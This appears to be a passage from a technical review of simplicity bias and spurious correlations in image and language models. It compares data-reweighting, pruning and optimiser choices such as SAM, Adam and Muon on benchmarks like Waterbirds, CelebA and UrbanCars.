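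The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues list for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object next to the car. Training compute is relative to ordinary training and excludes tuning.

| Method | Group labels used for | Cost | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
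|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 1 | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Balancing known groups | training | 1 | 86.3% | 85.0% | 73.9% |
| Group DRO | training | 1 | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | part of training | 1 | 90.4% | 80.1% | 44.5% |
| JTT | tuning | 5–6 | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| EIIL | tuning | 1 | 83.5% | 81.7% | 50.6% |
| SPARE | tuning | 1 | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |

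Balancing the known groups gives most of the possible improvement on Waterbirds. On UrbanCars, SPARE did slightly better than the methods that train with group labels and much better than JTT and EIIL. On coloured digits where 99.5% of each class had the same colour, worst-group accuracy was 0% with ordinary training, 72.8% with EIIL, 74.5% with JTT, 82.2% with balancing of known groups and 83.0% with SPARE.

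To find out why SPARE did better, Yang and colleagues combined its groups with other training methods on Waterbirds. JTT's copying reached 86.2% with SPARE's groups and 83.1% with its own, but the results varied by about 3.5 points between runs. Group DRO reached 87.6% with SPARE's groups and 83.5% with EIIL's. SPARE's own sampling reached 91.6%, so how one amplified the groups mattered about as much as how well one identified them.

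### Two spurious features at once

Removing one spurious correlation can strengthen another. On UrbanCars, Yang and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls when the background or the nearby object is unusual for the type of car. When JTT selected examples after two epochs instead of one, the fall in accuracy grew from 8.1 to 23.3 points for unusual backgrounds but shrank from 13.3 to 5.3 points for unusual objects, so the network relied less on the object but more on the background.

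Yang and colleagues explain that JTT and EIIL misidentify many minority examples as majority ones, so the methods have to give the few they find a very large weight, which also amplifies any other correlation among those examples. When both features were unusual, JTT lost 40 to 52 points of accuracy and SPARE lost 8.9. However, the 8.9 is inconsistent with SPARE's accuracies elsewhere in the same paper, which imply a loss of 19.7 points, about half of JTT's smallest loss.

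Researchers already knew about the spurious correlation in each of these datasets. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of nine broad classes of photographs, Yang and colleagues looked through SPARE's clusters and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and so misclassified many frogs. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3% and lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 95.4%. JTT reached the same accuracy on these frogs but lowered accuracy on minority insects from 91.7% to 75.0%. The frog percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 test images, in which case the improvement amounts to three frogs, so the gain in accuracy is less convincing than the discovery of the correlation between leaves and insects.

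### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining freezes all of a normally trained network except its final linear layer, then refits that layer on data with balanced groups. This can work only if the frozen layers already contain information about the core feature. The 90.4% on Waterbirds shows that they did, even though the original classifier made little use of that information on minority images.

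In Shah's experiments, shuffling the complex features had no effect on the output, but the earlier layers may still have contained some trace of them. Some of the simplicity bias may lie in how the last layer combines features, which retraining that layer on a small balanced dataset can correct. Retraining only the last layer does worse on UrbanCars, where it scores 44.5%, far below the 73.9% from training the whole network on balanced groups. Either the frozen features contain too little information about the car, or a new linear layer cannot separate that information from the two spurious features.

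### Balancing by pruning

Removing majority examples can also balance groups. Pruning methods usually score examples by difficulty, but on data with a spurious feature, such scores mostly measure whether that feature agrees with the label. Fazla and Hashemi tested this with EL2N, the loss-like difficulty score described earlier. On Waterbirds, keeping the tenth of examples with the lowest scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.9%, while keeping the tenth with the highest gave 88.1%. On MetaShift, another image dataset with spurious correlations, however, keeping the highest-scoring tenth gave 35.2%, far below the 66.0% from a random tenth. A 2025 benchmark by Dharmasiri and colleagues, which Fazla and Hashemi cite, also found that selecting examples by common scores does not reliably lead to high worst-group accuracy.

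Fazla and Hashemi's own method separates the difficulty of the two features by training two models. The first is meant to learn only the spurious feature. After every epoch, each example gets the weight

exp(−loss/median loss)

An example with almost no loss gets full weight, one with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with twice the median gets 0.14. This weighting is the opposite of upsampling late-learned examples, and it makes the model rely even more on what it learns first.

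The second model trains with the first model's log-probabilities added to its outputs. With two classes, if the first model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, that class starts with a lead of log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and the second model has little left to learn from the example. If the first model gives it 0.01, the correct class starts 4.6 behind, and the second model has to make up the difference. The second model therefore learns mostly from examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong class.

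An example's average loss under the first model then measures how badly the spurious feature fits it, and its average loss under the second measures how difficult its core feature is. The method keeps the examples that the spurious feature fits badly and fills the remaining places with others that cover a range of core difficulty. An ordinary model trained on the selected tenth of Waterbirds reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% for training on all the images with balanced classes. Fazla and Hashemi used no group labels for training or tuning.

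A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, and the minority groups contain about 240. If pruning keeps nearly all of those 240, α drops from 0.95 to about 0.5, and the condition for the background to dominate no longer holds. Pruning then has the same effect as balancing the groups. A comparison with a random tenth, balanced using group labels, would show whether the scores contribute anything more.

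| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, balanced classes | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random tenth, balanced groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Tenth chosen by the two models | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, a variant of UrbanCars, the scores remove the need for group labels but add little else. On MetaShift, training on the selected tenth of the data worked clearly better than training on the random balanced tenth, so the choice of examples within a group may matter too. The same may be true of the coloured digits, but the random selection's results varied by 14 points between runs there.

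Pruning so much data lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 92.8%. The best version of D2, an older pruning method that combines difficulty with similarity between images, kept average accuracy at 96.8% and reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% without group labels. However, D2 did much worse on the coloured digits and UrbanCars-B.

### SAM and the quality of features

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, measured how well each feature can be decoded from a trained network's internal representation, whether or not the network's predictions use that feature. They froze the network and fitted a new last layer to predict one feature at a time, on data where the features were no longer correlated. The table gives the error of these new layers.

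| Dataset | Feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| CelebA | gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | bird | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Waterbirds | background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digit above photograph | photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |

SAM gave a lower error for every feature in the table, though the difference for the Waterbirds background is no larger than the spread between runs. These errors do not measure worst-group accuracy, because the new layers were fitted to balanced data. The results suggest that SAM would be a good first step before last-layer retraining.

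In Waterbirds, the background was harder to read from the network than the bird, although people usually call the background the simple feature. One likely reason is that Springer and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds. Waterbirds may therefore be a poor test of simplicity bias for pretrained networks, even if it is a good test of robustness.

To explain SAM's effect, Springer and colleagues studied a version that moves only the last layer uphill on the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last layer weights an easy feature by 2 and a hard one by 0.5, and that a correctly classified example has values of 2 and 0.2 for these features. The output is 4.1, so the factor ℓ that scales the example's gradient is only 0.016. An uphill move of length 1 lowers the weights to about 1.0 and 0.4 and the output to 2.1, which raises ℓ to 0.11.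 The example now contributes almost seven times as much to the gradient, and the hard feature's weight is now 40% of the easy one's, up from 25%.

With a larger ℓ, examples that the easy feature already fits still help the model learn the hard feature. The change in relative weights makes steps along the hard feature larger compared with steps along the easy one. In a synthetic task, Springer and colleagues found that each change alone lowered the error on the hard feature, and that the two together matched the result of SAM's simplified form.

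Springer and colleagues compare the first change with JTT's upsampling. However, JTT gives more weight to examples that the model gets wrong, whereas in the example above SAM restores weight to one that the model already gets right. Restoring that weight can help only if such examples contain the core feature, as they do in Waterbirds.

### USEFUL and SAM on the same shifted data

Nguyen and colleagues compared USEFUL with SAM on Waterbirds. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, selected late-learned images at epoch 5, and tested on a set with balanced groups. SAM improved accuracy by 6.2 points and USEFUL by 5.8. The two methods came closer here than in any of the paper's other experiments, and USEFUL needs less computation.

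The result is an average over the groups, so it does not show how much the worst group gained. If half of the test images had mismatched backgrounds and accuracy on the others stayed the same, an overall gain of 5.8 points would mean a gain of 11.6 points on the mismatched images. That would be substantial, but well short of what SPARE achieved with pretrained networks. USEFUL also helped a pretrained ResNet-50 and further improved the network trained with SAM.

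Copying the selected images once worked this well even though it would lower the factor 2α − 1 only to 0.81 if the method selected exactly the minority images. As in the patch model, copying probably helps more once the network has fitted most majority images.

Nguyen and colleagues tested rare classes as well as rare combinations. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has ten times as many training images as the smallest, while the test set has the same number of images from each class. The table gives the test error of SGD and SAM after training on the unbalanced data and on data balanced by copying images from the small classes.

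| Training data | SGD | SGD with USEFUL | SAM | SAM with USEFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 10.01% | 9.53% | 8.85% | 8.22% |
| Classes balanced | 9.77% | 9.25% | 8.31% | 7.93% |

SGD's error falls by 0.24 points with class balancing, 0.48 with USEFUL, 1.16 with SAM and 2.08 with all three combined. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 1.88 points, whereas it would be smaller if the three methods did the same thing. USEFUL also removes a larger share of the errors under SAM (7%) than under SGD (5%). On this dataset, copying late-learned images adds to SAM's benefit.

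When only class sizes differed between training and test data, USEFUL helped more than balancing under SGD, but only by 0.24 points. Results varied by 0.13 to 0.17 between runs, so the order of the two is uncertain. SAM clearly did better than both. Nguyen and colleagues found that USEFUL copied more images from some of the larger classes than from the small ones, so its gain does not come from balancing. If balancing does help less, the reason may be that it shows each image of the smallest class about ten times, and many exact copies encourage memorisation, as the earlier experiments with larger upsampling factors suggest.

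### Adam against SGD

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues tested whether networks trained with Adam, which moves all weights by similar amounts, rely less on spurious features than networks trained with SGD. They added a small coloured patch to images of digits, red for one class and green for the other, and swapped the colours in the test images. A two-layer network classified 66.6% of the test images correctly when trained with SGD and 86% when trained with Adam. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which fits the idea that the SGD network had learned a simpler rule.

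A harder test used Dominoes, a dataset in which each image stacks a digit on a photograph of a car or truck. The digit matched the label in 95% of the training images. The table gives the network's worst-group accuracy after training, with the digit blacked out, and after its last layer was retrained on balanced groups.

| Optimiser | Original images | Digit removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
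| SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |

Adam helped in all three tests, but it left the network heavily dependent on the digit. Retraining the last layer of the SGD-trained network raised worst-group accuracy by 70 points, while switching to Adam raised it by 13, and doing both worked best. The earlier layers had therefore learned a good deal about the photographs even under SGD, and Adam improved what they learned.

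Adam also did clearly better than SGD when the core feature was complex by construction. In a dataset of random bits, the label depended on a nested rule over eight bits and had a correlation of 0.9 with one other bit. Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. When Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues retrained the last layer to predict the core rule, the correlation between its predictions and the rule was 0.51 after training with SGD and 0.87 after training with Adam.

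They also found higher worst-group accuracy with Adam on the standard benchmarks Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the model detects toxic comments, and mentions of gender, race or religion are spurious signs of toxicity.

### Muon against Adam and SGD

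Muon makes a weight matrix's update about the same size in every direction, so it should speed up the learning of weak core features. Vasudeva and colleagues compared optimisers on the coloured digits described earlier, where the background colour agrees with the label in 99% of training images. They found that all the optimisers classified the majority groups almost perfectly, but Muon was more accurate on the minority groups than normalised GD and sign descent, both with momentum, especially early in training.

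How Muon compared with Adam varied between datasets. On Dominoes, Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training, before and after retraining the last layer. It was also ahead of Adam early on, but Adam caught up. When Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, Adam did better than Muon. On CelebA with a pretrained ResNet-50, the two were about equal after more epochs. Muon beat SGD on both MultiNLI and CelebA.

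Pretraining affected the ranking of the optimisers on rare classes, as it had with spurious features. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which half of the classes were 20 times as common as the rest, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with Muon classified about 20% of the rare classes' test images correctly after one epoch, compared with fewer than 10% with normalised GD or sign descent. The optimisers performed similarly when all classes were equally common, so Muon's advantage was related to the imbalance. When the network started from ImageNet weights, Adam did best on the rare classes, followed by Muon and sign descent. Pretraining may already supply the features that a network trained from scratch learns late, which would leave Muon less to improve.

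Vasudeva and colleagues approximated Muon's update with one round of matrix multiplication instead of the usual five, which makes their results harder to apply to other uses of Muon. One round leaves the singular values less equal than five would, so a standard implementation might balance learning more strongly.

### Muon compared with a weighted loss

On the coloured digits, reweighting by group directly corrects the imbalance. The factor 2α − 1 is 0.98, and giving each minority image 99 times the weight of a majority image would reduce it to zero. As described earlier, Muon with the ordinary loss had a similar but weaker effect, and combining Muon with reweighting worked best early in training.

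This partly supports the claim that changing the optimiser can replace changing the data. Muon provides some of the benefit of reweighting when the groups are unknown, but group labels are worth using when available. The comparison covers only one simple dataset with an unusually strong correlation. Both advantages are also clearest early in training. In the linear theory, Muon reaches the same final solution as gradient descent, and the effect of reweighting can fade once a network fits all its training data.

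Muon also relies on group labels, though for tuning rather than in its updates. Vasudeva and colleagues chose its learning rate and momentum by group-balanced accuracy on the coloured digits and by worst-group accuracy on the validation data of Dominoes, MultiNLI and CelebA. They tuned the other optimisers in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but someone who tunes Muon for average accuracy might choose different settings and get a lower worst-group accuracy.

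The data methods also rely on group labels for tuning. JTT and EIIL use a validation set with group labels to decide when to stop training the first model, and JTT also uses it to decide how many copies to make of the examples that model misclassifies. SPARE uses it only to choose among the first one or two epochs, and on Restricted ImageNet Yang and colleagues chose the epoch by inspecting the clusters. Inspecting a few clusters is easier than labelling thousands of images, but it works only if a person can recognise the spurious feature.

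### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Results for the same method on Waterbirds vary too much between papers to be combined into one ranking. Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 62.8% for ordinary training with balanced classes, while Fazla and Hashemi report 81.2%. That 18-point difference is about twice the gap between JTT and SPARE. The two papers also list 83.5% and 77.2% for EIIL, and 78.5% and 58.7% for group DRO on coloured digits. Weight decay, training length and the choice of final checkpoint can all affect worst-group accuracy, and papers often copy the scores of older methods from elsewhere.

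Fazla and Hashemi's most reliable comparisons are on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, where they ran every method themselves. On UrbanCars-B, balancing known groups reached 74.5%, group DRO 71.3%, last-layer retraining 77.5% and their pruning method 84.3%. On MetaShift, the first three methods scored between 74.1% and 75.7%, and pruning scored 79.4%, with a spread of 2.2 points over three runs. Fazla and Hashemi did not test SPARE. None of the experiments above compares the worst-group accuracy of SPARE or pruning with that of SAM, Adam or Muon, so we cannot tell from the data methods' higher scores on Waterbirds how much better they are than a change of optimiser.

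### Balanced groups can still have unequal accuracy

Balancing works on Waterbirds because the groups differ in how often the background agrees with the label, but it does not remove a difference in difficulty between groups. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun built a task from CIFAR-100 with two groups of equal size and no spurious correlation. The network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group.

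The amplification factor is the ratio d/d₀, where d₀ is the difference in test accuracy between the two groups when a separate network is trained on each, and d is the difference when one network is trained on both. If separate networks scored 98% and 88%, for example, and a joint one scored 97% and 82%, the factor would be 15/10, or 1.5.

In the experiment, the joint network eventually classified all training images in both groups correctly, but its test accuracy remained lower on the hard group. This gap was widest after a few steps, then settled at a larger value than with separate training. The results are consistent with the network learning the easy group's features first and memorising part of the hard group, although the experiment did not test for memorisation.

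Bell and Sagun also found larger performance gaps between groups when they trained a model on all the groups together than when they trained a separate model on each. This held for racial groups in age estimation from faces, and for households of different incomes in recognition of everyday objects, even with balanced group sizes. Adding data for the disadvantaged group or oversampling it gave encouraging early results, which suggests that the harder group may need more than an equal share of the training data.

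It is hard to predict which group that will be. Bell and Sagun compared how difficult pairs of classes were for different networks, and the difficulty ranking changed with the architecture. The distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6% of the differences in difficulty. This favours methods such as USEFUL and SPARE, which use the model itself to find what it learns late. It also means examples selected with one model may not suit another.

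## When learning features more evenly makes a model worse

Researchers long credited simplicity bias for the success of large networks, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, because a network biased towards simple functions is less likely to memorise its training data. The methods described so far treat this bias as a fault, but learning features more evenly could remove a useful bias, and experiments from 2026 show cases where it does.

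### Tasks that suit simple functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the bias by altering the activation function, the nonlinear step each neuron applies to its input. ReLU, the usual choice, favours functions without sharp changes. For each dataset, they trained small networks repeatedly and adjusted the shape of the activation function to raise accuracy on held-out data.

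On four standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, this search gained very little. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, it found more irregular functions that clearly raised accuracy. In such data, a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer. The search also helped on the image datasets when the network had to output the class as a number instead of choosing among classes.

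USEFUL lowers the error on CIFAR-10 by nearly one percentage point for a three-layer perceptron, the kind of network that Teney and colleagues used. This is compatible with their result, because they measured how much a network's output varies along straight lines between training images, and USEFUL could help a network learn rare features without making its output more irregular. ReLU could also be nearly optimal even if a gain of a point or less is possible.

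*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* found that the best level of bias also depends on the kind of robustness needed. The study modified CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, then fine-tuned them. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from a shifted distribution, while those with a weaker bias better resisted small pixel changes designed to cause errors. The first result doesn't necessarily contradict Waterbirds, where relying on the simple feature hurts under a shift, because "stronger bias" here means more sensitivity to smooth variation in an image relative to fine detail, and the smooth part may not be the spurious one.

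### A faint shortcut and a bright one

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) make the most direct case against learning features evenly. They added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different position for each digit. In training, either the shape or the pixel is enough to identify the digit, but only the shape would be useful on ordinary images.

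When shown digits with the pixel associated with a different digit, a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs with SGD followed the shape more often than the pixel. One trained with Muon did the opposite. SGD's preference for the shape remained stable over 100 epochs of training. With either optimiser, a linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer identified both the shape and the pixel perfectly. Both networks had therefore learned both features, and the optimiser affected how much weight each feature got.

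Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of the features. At the standard brightness, the shape is stronger than the pixel, so SGD learns it first and relies on it for longer. Muon learns both at the same time, which gives the pixel more influence. If this explanation is right, a brighter pixel should reverse the result, and it did. On images without the pixel, SGD was more accurate than Muon when the training pixel was faint and less accurate when it was bright.

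The condition Fazla and Hashemi derived for early training also predicts a reversal. When the spurious feature always agrees with the label, as it does here, the condition depends only on which feature is stronger. They confirmed the condition by training a linear model with one core and one spurious input, varying the strength of each input and how often the spurious one agreed with the label.

The pixel is a simpler feature than the shape by Shah's count of linear pieces, because a linear classifier can detect it. SGD still favoured the shape as long as the pixel was faint. In this experiment, SGD was biased towards strong features, and a strong feature can be the core one.

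The reversal also occurred when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel, and Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint. The gains of Adam and Muon on rare groups, described in the previous section, therefore do not extend to all spurious features. The brightness comparison uses the highest accuracy each network reached during training. This is a weakness because stopping at that point requires test images without the shortcut, which someone unaware of the shortcut would not have.

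### Memorising pairs instead of finding the shared rule

Learning features more evenly can also stop a network from detecting that several tasks are the same. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that has seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task is to turn each number into a particular output vector. Each input domain has its own encoder and each output domain its own decoder, but all the data passes through one shared layer, a 64 × 64 matrix.

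Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain. The network trained with SGD gave the right outputs for all 49. The network trained with spectral gradient descent fitted the 14 training combinations equally well but did poorly on the other 35. The SGD network used about four directions in the shared layer, one for each number, while the spectral gradient descent network used many more.

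The difference comes from how gradients add up. A direction in the shared layer that serves all 14 combinations receives a gradient from each of them, so gradient descent learns it faster than a direction that serves only one. Once the shared direction fits the data, little error remains to train the others. Spectral descent makes the update equally large in every direction, so the shared direction is no longer learned faster.

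The same equalising helped models trained with Muon learn rare facts in the invented biographies. One person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's, so a model has to memorise each fact separately, and it helps to learn them all at a similar speed. In the routing task, by contrast, the 14 combinations are instances of one rule, and the network generalises only if it learns them as instances of that rule.

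### Simplicity bias as an implicit curriculum

Dragutinović and colleagues describe simplicity bias as an implicit curriculum, in which gradient descent makes a network learn a simple solution first and then add to it. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, the network first learns one direction while the others stay near zero. The loss then levels off near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes, until the next direction begins to grow. Muon avoids these plateaus, which makes it faster, but it also skips the simpler intermediate solutions.

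They prove a similar result for the kind of linear-attention model that Gangavarapu and colleagues used to study SAM. Gradient descent trains the model's heads one at a time, whereas spectral descent trains them all at the same rate. In a simulation with 20 heads and two directions to learn, gradient descent activated no more heads than the task required, while spectral descent activated all 20.

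A test of the idea on a transformer with ordinary softmax attention used sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in equal steps. A step of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a step of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The transformer had two layers with two heads each. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was tested on whether it could continue sequences with a step of −2.

The network trained with SGD predicted these sequences almost as well as those with a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly. Adam and AdamW also failed. One head contributed more than the other in the SGD network, while the two contributed more equally in the Muon network. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that the SGD network learned the structure of the cycle. It may instead have learned an easier rule. Each sequence has 80 numbers and repeats at least every eight, so copying the number from eight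 positions back predicts most of it correctly. Copying would still be a single rule that covers every step size, and the Muon network failed to learn such a rule.

SGD's advantage depended heavily on the set-up. It remained with three or four heads per layer and with a different missing step, but disappeared with cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation, feed-forward layers between the attention layers, or lower-rank heads. Most language models use the first three of these. Neither optimiser generalised in the versions where the advantage disappeared, so the experiment shows that Muon can miss a shared rule but gives little reason to expect SGD to find one in a practical language model. Dragutinović and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Liu, Wang and Zhang in which GPT-2, a larger model, memorised more when trained with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

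### Small batches restore some of the order

The theory behind these objections uses the exact gradient, while practical training uses noisy gradients from small batches. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this noise can make Muon learn strong features first again.

Along a single direction, spectral descent uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the gradient is 0.1 along a strong feature and 0.02 along a weak one. Without noise, both signs are +1 and the features advance equally. If each batch adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is wrong almost half the time, and the average step is about 0.080 for the strong feature and 0.016 for the weak one. The strong feature's step is 5 times as large, just as its gradient is, so the average update resembles that of gradient descent.

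In a matrix reconstruction task, full-batch Muon learned all the directions together, while small batches made it learn them in order. Jacobs and Burkholz also trained a 20-layer linear network to recover a rule that used only a few inputs. They used sign descent, the form spectral descent takes in this network. With full batches, the network fitted the training data using many inputs and generalised badly, but with small batches it found the few inputs that the rule used.

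The evidence from practical models is less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches led to lower effective rank. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they also scaled up the learning rate.

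Noise does not always restore enough of the order to matter. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of 64 images in the pixel experiment and 14 examples in the routing task, and the disadvantages of Muon and spectral descent still appeared.

### More data can remove one shortcut and admit another

A preference for simple functions can also protect a model from complex, unreliable features. Marty and colleagues show this with their compression account, in which a network learns the rule that takes the fewest bits in total to describe the rule and encode its errors. In the first section's invented example, the bird-shape rule replaces the background rule at 3,600 images. Suppose a third rule also uses each photographer's style and preferred birds. If it takes 9,000 bits to write down and 0.01 extra bits per image, it replaces the bird-shape rule at 200,000 images. The network therefore learns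 the reliable bird-shape rule only with between 3,600 and 200,000 images, and both smaller and larger datasets lead to a rule that fails elsewhere.

Marty and colleagues tested both switches by training small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In the first test, the digit's shape always predicted the correct label, and its colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on shape when they had many.

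In the second test, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. The colours meant different things in two equally common groups of images, so colour alone was useless. A watermark, which was a strip of pixels at the edge of each image, identified the group. The watermark and colour together gave the label exactly, but using them required memorising 100 patterns. The networks relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when given more data. Limiting the amount of data would have kept them using the digit, which was the more reliable rule.

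Varying the noise in the features and the number of watermarks changed the dataset sizes at which networks switched between features, as predicted. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. But the predictions themselves relied on neural networks, because Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's description length by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up their excess loss before they had learned it. The result therefore shows that the amount of data a network needs to learn each feature alone predicts which one it will use when both are present. The features were also cleanly separable, and the real networks shifted between them gradually.

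### Do these objections apply to data changes?

Neither Dragutinović and colleagues nor Marty and colleagues trained on data with extra copies of the late-learned examples, so the table infers the effect by applying the reasoning behind upsampling to gradient descent on their datasets. The effect depends on what the late-learned examples contain.

| Training data | Learned first | Learned late | Likely effect of copying the late examples |
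|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel in 95% of images | pixel | images without the pixel | more reliance on shape |
| Bright pixel in every image | pixel | no particular group | little change |
| Faint pixel in every image | shape | oddly drawn digits | more reliance on the pixel |
| Colour right for 75% | colour | digits in the wrong colour | earlier switch to shape |
| Shape right for 85%, with watermarks | shape | digits with the wrong label | earlier switch to watermarks |

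The compression account gives a rough estimate of the last two effects, assuming the selection finds exactly the late examples and copies each one once. Using colour takes 0.81 bits per original image before copying and 1.21 after, so the helpful switch to shape would need about a third fewer original images. In the watermark data, using shape takes 0.61 bits before copying and 0.95 after, so the harmful switch away from shape would also need about a third fewer.

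The objection from the routing task applies less strongly to changing the data. Every batch contained each of the 14 combinations once, so the data had no imbalance to correct. If one combination appeared twice, a direction serving only that combination would receive two units of gradient, while the shared direction would receive 15, so gradient descent would still learn the shared rule first. Doubling the late-learned examples in the patch model also lowered the fast feature's initial advantage only slightly. A mild data change therefore leaves most of the implicit curriculum in place, whereas exact spectral descent can remove it.

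A data change can also target chosen examples, while an optimiser acts on every feature in the gradient. Someone who knows about the pixel could erase it or add copies of images without it. USEFUL and its counterpart for language models do not use such knowledge. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* lists familiar phrases, sentence templates, style and topic among the features that can make a text easy to predict. Its method amplifies the texts for which easy features are not enough, but it selects them without testing whether the remaining features are worth learning.

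Nguyen and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by limiting their claim to clean data, which they assume has no strong spurious correlations and only features that are relevant at test time. Under that assumption, any slow-learned feature is worth learning, and the cases with faint pixels and watermarks don't arise. However, it is hard to know whether a dataset meets the assumption. SPARE's clusters revealed a link between green leaves and insects in ordinary ImageNet photographs. In-distribution accuracy cannot reveal such a problem, because the spurious feature also predicts the label in the test images.

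Experiments with Muon, spectral descent and Adam have measured harm from learning features more evenly, but only in small networks and artificial tasks. In the closest experiments on upsampling, USEFUL improved accuracy on the balanced Waterbirds test set and on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, although those CIFAR-10 runs also used MixUp. The slow-learned feature in Waterbirds is the bird itself, so that result does not cover cases where the slow feature is spurious. Training on digits with a faint pixel, with and without USEFUL, would test this directly.

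Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether a data change could restore what Muon removes. They introduced the steps of the cycle task gradually, on four schedules, and none helped Muon much with the missing step. Training the weights in stages, with one head starting before the other, helped AdamW, but the result varied greatly with the learning rate. In this task, the order in which the network's parts began to learn mattered more than the order of the data.
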